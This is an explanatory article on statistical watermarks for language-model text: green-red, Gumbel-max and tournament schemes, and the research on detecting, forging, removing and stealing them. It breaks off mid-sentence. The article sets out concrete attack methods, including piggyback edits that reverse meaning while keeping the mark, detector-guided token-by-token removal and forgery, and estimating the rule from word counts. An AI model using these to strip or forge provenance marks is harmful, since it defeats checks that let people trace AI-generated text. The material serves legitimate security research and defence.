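# Public detectability, forgery and stealing of AI text watermarks

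## How a text watermark is written and read

A text watermark is a statistical signal in a language model's choice of words. Readers do not notice it, but a program with the right secret can find it, often in a passage of a few hundred words. The organisation that runs the model (the provider) adds the signal as the model writes, and a detector later looks for it in a text of unknown origin. Most proposed uses involve someone hiding a model's role in writing a text. In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned plagiarised essays, mass-produced propaganda and the imitation of a person's style to incriminate them.

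Without a watermark, a provider can still check whether its model wrote something by logging every output and searching the log. But answering outsiders' questions from the log risks exposing what other customers wrote. A classifier can learn to tell human prose from machine prose, but the difference it relies on shrinks as models get better at writing like people. A watermark avoids both problems because the provider deliberately makes the model's text detectably different from human prose.

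With the usual kind of watermark, only someone with the provider's secret key can check a text, so a teacher or a court has to ask the provider and trust its answer. Publishing the key would end that dependence, but it would also let anyone put the mark on text the model never wrote. Much of the research since 2023 is about whether a provider can let anyone check a watermark without also letting them forge it.

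### Tokens, probabilities and free choices

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 or more. At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

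Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Aaronson gave the example "The ball rolls down the", after which a model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99%, so the entropy is close to zero. At other points in a text, several words would fit about equally well, and the entropy is high.

All the watermarks below use a key to influence the random draw, so they can mark text only where the draw has more than one plausible outcome. If someone asks for the first 200 prime numbers, the marked and unmarked answers will be nearly identical, and no detector can reliably tell them apart. Computer code is a less extreme case that matters more in practice. *Mark My Words* (2023), a comparison of early schemes, found that the most efficient scheme it considered for code marked only 28% of programs at temperature 1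 and failed at lower temperatures. Better models may make this worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) notes that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can increase this certainty further.

### The green-red scheme

The best-known watermark comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In its secret-key form, the software does the following for each new token:

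1. It feeds the watermark key and the previous h tokens into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" part, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" part with the rest.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and recomputes the probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from the new probabilities.

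Adding δ to the green logits multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so if every token were equally likely, the chance of a green one would rise from 25% to 71%. The effect is much smaller when one token is already very likely. If a red token has a 99% probability and all the alternatives are green, which is the worst case, its probability falls only to about 93%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a simpler version that forbids red tokens outright. With half the vocabulary red, that version would often prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack", which is why the softer rule is needed.

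To check a text, the detector runs through it and repeats steps 1 and 2 at each position. It needs the key and the text. Course notes from MIT (2026) stress that it needs neither the prompt nor the model, which is just as well, since someone looking at a suspicious essay rarely has either. The detector then counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens it scored. A writer who knows nothing about the split lands on green with probability γ each time, so G should be near γT, and the test asks how far above that it lies:

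z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance alone would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then z = 30/6.1, or about 4.9. The p-value is the probability that a text written without knowledge of the rule would score at least this high. For z = 4.9, it is about one in two million under the usual normal approximation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 as an example threshold, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 100,000. A service that screened a million human-written essays at this threshold should expect to flag about thirty of them.

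Their experiments used OPT-1.3B, a small model by today's standards, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, to generate about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages, which averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. In one that it missed, the model had reproduced a sports article almost word for word from memory, which left almost no choice at each token, and z was −1.13.

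The calculation also assumes that tokens are green independently of one another, which isn't true of repeated text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name forty times gets forty green tokens from a single chance assignment. Counting each repeated sequence only once fixes this.

The context width, h, is the number of preceding tokens used to determine the split. With h = 1, the same preceding word always produces the same split, so an observer can tabulate which words the model favours after "the". Each extra token of context multiplies the number of splits by the size of the vocabulary, which soon makes simple tabulation impractical. But a wide context also makes the watermark fragile, because changing one word scrambles the colours of that word and the next h tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest h = 2 or 3 for the plain version of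 the scheme. Aaronson's prototype scored runs of five tokens, which amounts to h = 4.

### Gumbel-max sampling

The green-red scheme changes the model's probabilities. In 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, Aaronson found a way to watermark text without changing them. His scheme is now called Gumbel-max. For every candidate token, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself. It then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token.

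A rare token has a large exponent, which sharply lowers its score. With p = 0.01, even r = 0.9 shrinks to 0.9^100, about 0.00003, so the token wins only if its r is extremely close to 1. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) gives a short argument that, to someone who sees the numbers as random, each token still comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. Suppose token w has the number r. It beats a rival v when v's number is below r^(p_v/p_w), and for a uniformly random number the chance of that is r^(p_v/p_w). Multiplying over all the rivals gives r^((1 − p_w)/p_w), the chance that w beats every one of them. Averaging this over every r from 0 to 1 gives p_w.

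Anyone who can recompute r for each chosen token can test for the watermark. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens of the text. In unmarked text each r is uniformly random, so each term averages 1, and a text of n tokens scores about n with a standard deviation of √n. In marked text the r values tend to be closer to 1, which raises the score. If the model had two equally likely options at every step, the chosen r would be the larger of two random numbers and each term would average 1.5. A text of 200 tokens would then score around 300 instead of 200, a gap of about seven standard deviations, since the standard deviation for unmarked text of that length is about 14. With four equally likely options the average term rises to about 2.1. With only one possible option it stays at 1, and the watermark can't be detected.

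Aaronson proved a bound on the number of tokens needed for detection, which grows with log(1/α)/H², where α is the acceptable error rate and H is the average entropy per token. Lowering the error rate therefore takes relatively little extra text, while halving the entropy quadruples the text required. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) keeps the sampling rule but replaces the sum with a test that is, in theory, more efficient. OpenAI built a prototype but, according to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, never deployed it, partly because it worried that customers would dislike the idea and leave.

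### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described by Dathathri and colleagues, achieves a similar result with a knockout tournament. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens to get a seed, then uses the seed to derive m functions that each assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, often with many duplicates, and pairs them off. Each round uses the next function, and the candidate with the higher value wins, with ties broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token. The detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for the tokens in a text and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

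Both candidates in a pair come from the same distribution and the functions look random, so neither has an advantage on average, and the winner still follows the model's own probabilities. Letting three or more candidates compete in each match gives a stronger mark but no longer preserves those probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues mostly use m = 30 rounds. Each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less to the mark.

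In their tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel-max in texts of equal length, especially when entropy was low. They also compared about 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, with and without the mark, and found no significant difference in thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates. This is good evidence that users do not mind the mark, but it is weak evidence about what a determined tester could find out.

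### Distribution-preserving and undetectable

A watermark is distribution-preserving if, averaged over random keys, a single output has the model's ordinary distribution. The green-red scheme fails this by design. Gumbel-max and the two-candidate tournament achieve it for each single token, but not automatically for a whole text. When the same few tokens of context recur, so do the same random numbers, and the repeated bias can trap a model in loops. SynthID-Text therefore skips the watermark wherever a context repeats within a response, and Dathathri and colleagues prove that this rule makes the watermark distribution-preserving for the whole response.

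The words "averaged over random keys" matter because a real provider may keep one key for a long time. Under a fixed key, plain Gumbel-max has no randomness left, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, while an unmarked model at the same temperature would usually vary. A single answer looks ordinary, but a user who gets the same one twice can tell that something is unusual about the sampling.

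Undetectability is the stronger property that rules this out. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, defines it to mean that no efficient algorithm can tell the marked model from the original without the keys, even if it can send as many queries as it likes and base each one on earlier answers. Aaronson told AXRP that a user would have to break the pseudorandom function to notice his watermark. This holds for a single draw in a new context but not for repeated queries, and *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists his scheme as detectable, along with green-red.

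In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) showed that a tester needs little access to a model to detect a watermark. To test for green-red schemes, they asked a model to finish a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits, and placed a repeated digit just before the gap. An unmarked model may well pick one fruit more often than the others, but the digit should hardly affect its choices. With a watermark, changing the digit changes how the vocabulary is split, which can change the fruit the model picks most often.

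A different test works on a distribution-preserving scheme that takes its random numbers from a fixed list, starting at a random place each time. For any one prompt, such a model can give at most one distinct answer per starting point. With 256 starting points, a thousand requests to continue "This is the story of" should produce about 251 distinct continuations, while an unmarked model would give close to a thousand. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that distribution-preserving watermarks, too, are easy to detect in practice. Detecting a watermark gives an attacker a starting point, though it falls far short of revealing the rule behind it.

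### Why the key has to stay secret

The provider runs the model and marks its output. The verifier is anyone who wants to know whether a text carries the mark. The attacker wants the verifier to get the wrong answer, through either removal or forgery. Removal means changing watermarked text until the detector no longer flags it. Forgery means making text the model did not write pass as its output. An attacker may prepare for either by stealing, which means building an approximate copy of the secret rule from the model's outputs.

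Green-red, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text usually work as secret-key watermarks, meaning that the detector needs the same key that was used to write the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues presented their basic green-red version as a public watermark, without a secret key, so that social media platforms and others could run the detector themselves. But publishing the detector reveals the watermarking rule to everyone. A high z-score rules out that someone wrote the text without knowing the rule, but it cannot distinguish the provider's model from any other writer who knows it.

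Forgery then becomes easy. With the numbers from the worked case, a human text of 200 tokens has about 50 green ones when γ = 0.25, and it needs 75 to pass z > 4. The forger therefore has to turn about 25 red tokens green, or one token in eight. If a red word has three acceptable substitutes, the chance that at least one is green is 58%, and the detector gives the forger the colour of each. Every swap also changes the colours of the next h tokens, but the forger can recompute those too. The same method works against Gumbel-max, with high r in place of green. Running the procedure in reverse removes a watermark.

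Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much access to a detector helps forgers. They used human-written answers of about 220 tokens, a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand, and public keys throughout. Forgers who had neither a detector nor a stolen copy of the rule succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. When the detector gave a score for every token, a small language model that rewrote the answers made 78.6% of them pass as watermarked under a single-key green-red scheme and 20.8% under Gumbel-max. Swapping a tenth of the words worked far better against Gumbel-max (56.3%) than against green-red (1.3%), so the risk depends heavily on both the method and the scheme. A detector that returned only yes or no raised forgery to 1.1% at most. A detector was hardly needed for removal, since plain paraphrasing without one stripped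 the mark from 70% to 95% of watermarked texts.

In 2023, the AXRP host, Daniel Filan, asked Aaronson whether OpenAI could simply release the key. Within a minute, they came up with both attacks, including one in which a rival company builds an offensive chatbot and adds OpenAI's watermark to its output. Filan also pointed out that keeping the key secret means others have to trust the provider. If the police asked whether a model wrote a terrorist's letter, the provider could claim to have run the test and answer no. Aaronson said he would like a watermark with a private key for writing and a public key for checking, but did not know how to make one.

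Cryptographers have long had a similar tool for ordinary messages, the digital signature. The owner generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. To sign a message, the owner runs an algorithm on the message and the private key, which produces a short string called the signature. Anyone can then run a second algorithm on the message, the signature and the public key to check whether the signature is valid. The security rests on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so even someone who has the public key and has seen many signed messages cannot produce a valid signature for a new one. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines a watermark in a similar way, with a secret key for the algorithm that writes the watermark and a verification key for the algorithm that checks for it. Ordinary signatures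 are hard to adapt to watermarking for two reasons. A signature is separate from the message, so anyone who copies a paragraph into an email leaves it behind. It is also valid only for the exact message, so changing a single comma makes the check fail.

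## Why open checking, tolerance of edits and protection against forgery conflict

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for letting anyone check a watermark. One is privacy. Someone who wants to know whether a model wrote the summary of their medical record may not want to send that summary to the company that runs the model. The other is conflict of interest, which is also the problem in Filan's example of the terrorist's letter. If a provider is accused over a text, a court can't sensibly ask that provider whether the text carries its watermark.

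The provider's conflict of interest seems harder to solve than the privacy problem. A provider could promise to delete whatever people submit for checking, and many users would accept that. But people have much less reason to trust a provider's word when it is accused of having generated a text, and it can't prove its denial even when the denial is true. A court could appoint an expert to run the secret detector in confidence, but schools and newspapers can't do that for every doubtful text.

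Publishing the secret key would allow open checking, but anyone could then put the watermark in any text. Fairoze and colleagues add that attackers could flood the internet with watermarked human writing until nobody relied on the detector, and that a provider could no longer use its watermark to deny having generated a text.

### Completeness, soundness, robustness, undetectability and unforgeability

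Cryptographers define security by stating what an attacker can see and do, and what the attacker must be unable to achieve. A watermarking scheme has three algorithms. Gen makes a secret key, sk, and a verification key, vk. Wat uses sk to answer prompts with watermarked text. Ver uses vk to decide whether to flag a text. An attacker has vk if the watermark is publicly detectable, but with a secret-key watermark the provider keeps vk private and the attacker can at most submit texts to the detector.

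In the definitions below, an attacker is efficient if their running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ, which sets the key length. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every polynomial in λ, so longer keys can make it arbitrarily small.

- Completeness: the detector almost never misses the provider's own output, if that output is long enough and nobody has changed it.
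- Soundness: the detector almost never flags text that someone wrote without any dependence on the keys.
- Robustness: no efficient attacker who can request watermarked outputs and use the detector can make a text that is close to one of those outputs and that the detector misses.
- Undetectability: without the keys, no efficient test can tell the watermarked model from the original, even over many queries.
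- Unforgeability: no efficient attacker who can request watermarked outputs and use the detector can make a text that is far from all of those outputs and that the detector flags.

"Almost never" means with negligible probability, and "no efficient attacker can" means that an efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of success, since any attacker may get lucky. The green-red error rates from the last section, 1.6% of marked passages missed and about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts flagged, may be good enough for screening essays, but they are too high to count as negligible in this sense.

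Undetectability has a compact formula. Let Q be the original model and let A be any efficient test that ends by answering 0 or 1. Then

|Pr[A = 1 when it queries Wat] − Pr[A = 1 when it queries Q]| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) stands for a negligible quantity. As the last section showed, repeated queries expose a scheme that reuses a fixed list of random numbers. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, point out that choosing among several lists hides the pattern better but slows the detector, which has to try each one.

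Christ and Gunn want undetectability because nobody can measure the quality of text for every purpose. If no efficient test can distinguish marked text from unmarked text, then no efficiently computable quality measure can detect a loss. They concede that some noticeable changes might be acceptable if the text stays good. With a publicly detectable watermark, undetectability can hold only against people who lack the public key, since anyone who has it can run the detector.

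### Why soundness is too weak

The definition of soundness excludes most of the attackers a provider should worry about. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* stresses that the attacker in this definition must act independently of both keys. Watermarked text depends on the secret key, so this attacker has never seen any, and they can't submit a draft to the detector and revise it. The definition of robustness allows the attacker to see watermarked text and to use the detector this way.

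A forger who holds the published green-red key from the last section can make the detector flag a human text as watermarked by swapping about one word in eight. The scheme can still be sound, because soundness covers only text written without the key.

Soundness was a reasonable choice for the first uses of watermarks. An honest student who writes an essay alone is very unlikely to match a randomly chosen key. A company that filters its own model's output from its training data loses little if it discards a few human texts by mistake. Soundness is less suited to blaming someone for a text, since a person with a motive may have arranged the match.

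Soundness also leaves some honest writers unprotected against false accusations. If someone reads a model's answer and rewrites it so heavily that little of the wording survives, their text still depends on the watermarked output, so the definition doesn't cover it. The same paper suggests that such cases could become more common as people absorb phrases from the models they read. Unforgeability covers these writers because it limits what the detector may flag, regardless of how the text was produced.

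Fairoze and colleagues use the word "soundness" for their own version of unforgeability, so the two papers' terms don't line up.

### Why the ordinary standard for signatures is too strict

Under the ordinary standard for digital signatures, an attacker who has the public key and signatures on any messages they choose must not be able to produce a valid signature on any other message, even one that differs by a single comma.

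A robust watermark cannot meet the signature standard. If someone corrects a typo in a watermarked article, a robust detector still flags it. But the model never wrote the corrected text, so under the standard it counts as a successful forgery. A scheme that met the standard would have to reject every edited text, and then anyone could remove the watermark by changing one character.

*Unforgeable Watermarks* resolves this by making "close" and "far" part of the definition. A closeness predicate, Φ, is a rule that takes two texts and returns 1 if they count as close and 0 if they don't. If y ranges over the outputs the attacker has seen and ζ is the text the attacker submits, the scheme should satisfy

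Ver(vk, ζ) = 1 if and only if Φ(ζ, y) = 1 for some y,

except with negligible probability. The "if" half is robustness, since every text close to an output must pass. The "only if" half is unforgeability, since nothing else may. If Φ returns 1 only for identical texts, the "only if" half becomes the ordinary standard for signatures.

The simplest predicate uses Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The paper applies it to bits, but words make an easier example. Two texts of 200 words might count as close if they differ in at most 10 positions. Replacing ten words then keeps a text close to the original, but deleting the first word moves every later word by one place, so nearly all positions differ. According to the paper itself, this predicate misses a wide class of removal attacks.

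Texts also vary in length, and a student may copy two paragraphs into a longer essay. The full definitions therefore apply to passages of a set length within the submitted text. Robustness means that the detector flags the essay if it contains such a passage that is close to part of an output. Unforgeability means that the detector flags the essay only if it contains such a passage. The set length can differ between the two properties, in which case the scheme doesn't guarantee whether some texts will be flagged.

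Fairoze and colleagues define closeness more strictly, as an exact run of copied tokens. Any flagged text must share a run of at least δ_s tokens with a genuine output. Detection is reliable for an unedited output of at least δ_c tokens, and the mark survives editing if a run of at least δ_r tokens stays intact. These lengths must satisfy δ_s ≤ δ_c ≤ δ_r. If each complete mark took up 300 tokens and the marks followed one another without gaps, someone would have to copy 599 tokens in a row to be sure of including a whole one. The mark therefore survives in a long enough verbatim quotation, but lightly editing every sentence removes it.

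A more generous Φ protects better against removal, but it lets more altered texts count as the provider's. Both predicates also measure wording, while the harm from a false attribution usually comes from the meaning. Adding "not" to a 200-word statement can reverse its meaning but barely changes the wording.

A predicate based on meaning would need a reliable way to compare meaning, and today's tools are unreliable in just this case. Researchers usually compare texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) notes that embeddings often miss large shifts in meaning that come from small edits. Similarly, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* that an attacker could make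 the best image embedding models give different pictures similar embeddings.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* proposes another solution, which it calls recoverability. A recoverable scheme returns the original passage along with its verdict. A reader who sees that the model wrote "safe" where the submitted text has "unsafe" can judge who is responsible, so that judgment no longer depends on Φ alone.

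None of this proves that open checking, robustness and unforgeability are logically incompatible, and *Unforgeable Watermarks* gives a construction that has all three for substitutions within fixed blocks of text. The conflict comes from the limits of existing tools. In February 2025, the paper on images stated that no existing scheme combined the three. Signed metadata, which accompanies a file, offered open checking and unforgeability but was easy to lose, while watermarks were robust but needed secret detectors. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues still knew of no cryptographic text watermark that was robust, fast and publicly verifiable.

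### What one changed word does to the score

The 200-token text from the last section shows how a forger can exploit a robust detector. It had 80 green tokens where chance would give 50, so z was about 4.9. Suppose the text is a medicine leaflet in which each word is one token, and someone changes "unsafe" to "safe" in the sentence about pregnancy.

With a context width of h = 1, the swap can change the colour of only two tokens, the new word and the word after it. In the worst case for the forger, both turn from green to red, so the green count falls to 78 and z = 28/6.1, or about 4.6. The detector still flags the text with great confidence, so the leaflet's dangerous advice now carries the provider's watermark.

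The average loss is much smaller. A token in this text is green 40% of the time, and a recoloured token is green 25% of the time, so a swap, which recolours two tokens, loses 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 green tokens on average. A forger could make about 16 scattered swaps, or one word in twelve, before the average count dropped to 75, the lowest that passes z > 4. Inserting "not" removes at most one green token and leaves z at about 4.7.

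A wider context gives only limited help. With h = 4, one swap can change the colour of five tokens. Even if all five went from green to red, the green count would be 75 and z about 4.1, so the text would still pass.

### Piggyback forgery

Piggyback forgery changes the meaning of a genuinely watermarked text with a few edits that don't remove the watermark. *RLSpoofer* (2026) lists it beside two other kinds of forgery, one guided by a detector's answers and one that trains a model to imitate the watermark. Piggyback forgery needs the least preparation of the three, because the forger only has to ask the model for one text and edit it, without knowing anything about the key.

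The standard study is *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). It defines robustness by an edit distance ε, meaning that the detector should still flag a watermarked text after up to ε edits. This makes the watermark harder to remove, but it also lets a forger make up to ε edits to a watermarked text and still have it flagged.

They work out the budget for Unigram, a green-red scheme that uses one split of the vocabulary for the whole text. Inserted words don't depend on the key, so on average they are green at the chance rate and leave the surplus of green tokens unchanged. They do make the text longer, which raises the standard deviation. If a text of l tokens has score z and the forger inserts s more, the new score is on average

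z′ = z √(l / (l + s)).

If a forger adds s tokens to a watermarked text of l tokens with detection score z, the text stays above a threshold τ, on average, as long as s/l ≤ z²/τ² − 1. A stronger watermark therefore lets the forger add more tokens. With τ = 4 and z = 4.9, the limit is 0.5, so a forger could add about 100 tokens to a text of 200. With z = 6, the limit is 1.25, so the forger could add 250 tokens and would have written most of the flagged text. About 86% of the limits that Pang and colleagues measured on real outputs satisfied the formula.

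Their experiments used 500 prompts and two models that were common at the time, Llama-2-7B and the older OPT-1.3B. They tested the green-red scheme with h = 1, Unigram, and a scheme called Exp, which applies the Gumbel-max rule to a fixed list of 256 sets of random numbers. For the first two, half the vocabulary was green, δ was 2, the threshold was z = 4 and outputs ran to 200 tokens. For Exp, outputs were at most 70 tokens, and the detector flagged any text with a p-value below 0.05. That threshold flags one unmarked text in twenty, so the results for Exp are weaker evidence than the rest.

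In one experiment, toxic words were inserted at random positions until the detector no longer flagged the text as watermarked. Under every scheme, the median Llama-2-7B output was still flagged after insertions of more than 20% of its length (20% is 40 words in a 200-token text). An OpenAI model that screens for harmful content then rated the texts as violations with a median confidence above 0.8, compared with about 0.01 before the insertions. The experiment measures how much editing the detector tolerates, but text with toxic words scattered at random would fool few readers.

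Their other experiment is closer to what a real forger would do. They asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words of each green-red output so that it became inaccurate or meant the opposite. Of the edited texts, 94.17% kept a z-score above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged that 92 were fluent and had inaccurate or opposite content.

In one example, the model wrote that people had used computers for 70 years and that the ENIAC was 1000 times faster than other calculators. Changing "70" to "700" and "faster" to "slower" lowered the z-score from 4.93 to 4.36. In another, changing "flew" to "never flew" in a sentence about the first commercial plane on the US East Coast lowered z from 6.01 to 5.03, and the text still passed easily. That drop is larger than the recolouring of two tokens can explain in a text of that length, perhaps because the detector split the edited text into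 tokens differently.

Pang and colleagues repeated the tests with h = 4. The wider context reduced the number of toxic words that could be added to a text while it still passed as watermarked, but it had little effect on small, fluent edits, as the leaflet example suggests.

The models are old, but a better model wouldn't change the arithmetic behind the finding. A person could make these edits by hand, and any current chatbot could make them at scale. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark alone can't prove that a text is authentic. They suggest adding a fragile mark based on a digital signature, which an attacker without the private key couldn't repair after an edit. An innocent correction also breaks the signature, so a reader can't tell from a broken one whether someone fixed a typo or reversed the meaning. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting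 Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, still describe a dilemma for schemes with a single signal, and combine a robust signal with a fragile one to avoid it.

### Several keys make stealing harder and removal easier

An attacker who wants to mark a wholly new text has to learn the watermarking rule first, usually by collecting many outputs. One defence is to switch between several keys, so that the collected outputs mix different patterns. Pang and colleagues tested this against an existing stealing attack, using 2.2 million tokens of output from Llama-2-7B. With a single green-red key, 91% of the forgeries passed as watermarked. With three keys, 13% did, and with more than seven, almost none did.

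Changing keys also makes the watermark easier to remove. At each step, the green-red scheme favours half the vocabulary, and the key determines which half. An attacker can send the same unfinished sentence to the model several times and count how often each word comes next. If the provider uses a different key each time, the biases tend to cancel out and the counts approach the model's ordinary probabilities. The attacker then draws a word according to the counts, adds it to the sentence and repeats.

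Pang and colleagues calculate how well this works in a simplified case. The model always picks its top-scoring token, half the vocabulary is green, and three other tokens could overtake the unmarked model's choice if the watermark raised their scores. With answers under 13 different keys, there is at least a 71% chance that the most frequent answer is the token the unmarked model would have chosen.

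In their experiments, removal succeeded 36.2% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with more than seven. The detector tried every key and took the highest score, and they raised its threshold as they added keys to keep false positives below one in a thousand. The resulting text also read well, because the attacker was in effect sampling from the original model. Exp depends on its 256 sets of random numbers, and 13 queries per token were enough to remove its watermark.

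Three keys were the best compromise they found, though both attacks still worked too often to ignore. They recommend limiting how many queries each user can make. This sharply reduced the success of stealing in their tests, but it would also restrict legitimate heavy users.

This trade-off may matter less than it appears to from the percentages. At 13 queries per token, an attacker needs 2,600 queries to remove the watermark from a 200-token text. Milis and colleagues later found that plain paraphrasing removes most watermarks without those queries. If removal is already easy, a provider that mainly fears being blamed for forged text loses little by adding keys.

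### An open detection interface helps both attacks

Many proposals for public checking keep the key secret and let people submit texts to the provider's server. Pang and colleagues tested such a service, which returned a z-score or p-value for each text. To remove the mark, their attacker built a response one token at a time. At each step the watermarked model supplied its five most likely next tokens and their probabilities, as OpenAI's interface could do at the time. The attacker submitted candidates to the detector and favoured the ones that lowered the score. With half the vocabulary green, at least one of five candidates is red about 97% of the time, so the attacker nearly always had a natural red token to choose.

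To forge the watermark, the attacker used a separate, unwatermarked model that could write anything. At each step, they chose whichever of its three most likely tokens had the highest detection score. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Scheme | Removal, Llama-2-7B | Removal, OPT-1.3B | Forgery, Llama-2-7B | Forgery, OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-red | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
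| Unigram | 96% | 77% | 98% | 100% |
| Exp | 96% | 86% | 85% | 93% |

Forgery took about three queries per token, or roughly 600 for a text of 200 tokens, and removal took between 1.5 and 3.3 per token. Removal did not noticeably harm the text. For the green-red scheme on Llama-2-7B, the median z-score fell to 1.43, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, was 6.17, close to the 6.28 for ordinary watermarked output.

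The result for forgery matters more, because the interface gave the attacker information about the watermark that they would otherwise have had to steal. They needed no samples from the provider's model. They could also choose the whole content of the forged text, which piggyback forgery doesn't allow. But the attack depends on the detector returning a score. In later tests by Milis and colleagues, a detector that returned only yes or no helped forgers very little.

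### Adding noise to the detector's answers

Pang and colleagues propose that the service add random noise to the score. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. The forger learns a word's colour by changing the word and seeing how the score moves. With enough noise, the forger can't tell that movement from chance, but the large difference between marked and unmarked texts remains visible.

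The amount of noise depends on how far one replacement can move the score. For the green-red scheme this is at most

Δ = (h + 1) / √(γ(1 − γ)l),

where γ is the green fraction and l is the length of the text. In the leaflet example it comes to 2/6.1, or about 0.3, which is the fall from 4.9 to 4.6. The service draws noise from a bell curve whose width is proportional to Δ times a chosen strength σ. Pang and colleagues settled on σ = 4, so the noise drowns out the effect of a single word.

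A forger could try to average the noise away by submitting the same text many times. To prevent this, the service computes the noise from the text and a secret key. The same text always gets the same noise, and someone without the key can't predict or subtract it.

For the green-red scheme on Llama-2-7B, the noise cut successful forgeries from 98% to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%. Across the other schemes and models, forgery fell to around 20% or less. The noise was chosen to keep the loss of accuracy within two percentage points. That loss matters little for a casual check, but a detector that is wrong a few times in a hundred is a poor basis for an accusation.

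The noise protects less against removal. An attacker who gets useless answers from the detector chooses almost at random among likely words, which still weakens the watermark. A forger can also replace several words at once to change the detection score by more than the noise, although this takes many more queries. Pang and colleagues therefore also recommend query limits and identity checks, so that one person can't spread an attack over many accounts. Someone who only wants to check a private document would then have to identify themselves first.

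The defence also requires the provider, or someone it trusts, to run the detector, because anyone who had the whole program could read the secret key, subtract the noise and resume the attack. Users would still have to send their text to a server and believe its answer, which are the two things public detection is meant to avoid.

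## Learning a watermark's rule by counting words in its output

Noise and query limits protect a watermark's detector, but an attacker can learn the watermark's rule without using the detector. The rule makes some words more common than they would otherwise be, so someone who collects enough of the provider's output can estimate which words the rule favours. Milis and colleagues conclude that this risk comes from deploying a watermark at all, not from making its detector public.

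*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) is the main study of this kind of stealing. In an earlier proof of concept, a person wrote the forged text by hand. Jovanović and colleagues automated both estimating the watermark's rule and writing the forged text.

### Estimating the colour of one word

Suppose an unmarked model writes "house" after "old" 2% of the time. The provider adds a green-red watermark with h = 1, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, and the tokens that are green after "old" hold a quarter of the probability. The watermark multiplies each green token's probability by e², or about 7.39. The values for all tokens now add up to 0.75 + 0.25 × 7.39 = 2.60, so each is divided by 2.60 to make the total 1. The probability of "house" rises to 0.02 × 7.39 / 2.60, or about 0.057, if it is green, and falls to 0.02 / 2.60, or about 0.008, if it is red.

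An attacker who has seen "old" 300 times should therefore find "house" after it about 17 times if "house" is green and about two times if it is red. Calling "house" green whenever it appears at least seven times gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time in either case. With only 100 sightings of "old", the best cut-off is wrong about 4% to 8% of the time.

More generally, let n be the number of sightings and let p_g and p_r be the word's probabilities when it is green and when it is red. The best cut-off lies about

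√n (√p_g − √p_r)

standard deviations from each expected count. In the example this is 2.6. Both probabilities shrink in proportion to the word's ordinary probability, so a word that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many sightings. A stronger watermark needs fewer. With δ = 4, the setting Jovanović and colleagues used, about 120 sightings do the work of 300.

The attacker doesn't know the word's ordinary probability and has to estimate that too. Jovanović and colleagues assume that the provider offers no unmarked output, so their attacker gives the same prompts to a different, openly available model and counts words in its answers. This estimate is rough, because a word that the provider's model uses more often than the other model does, even without the watermark, will look green. But using the same model for both sets of answers made no notable difference to their results.

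For each token T and context c, they divide the frequency of T after c in watermarked text, f_w, by its frequency after c in ordinary text, f_b. The score is

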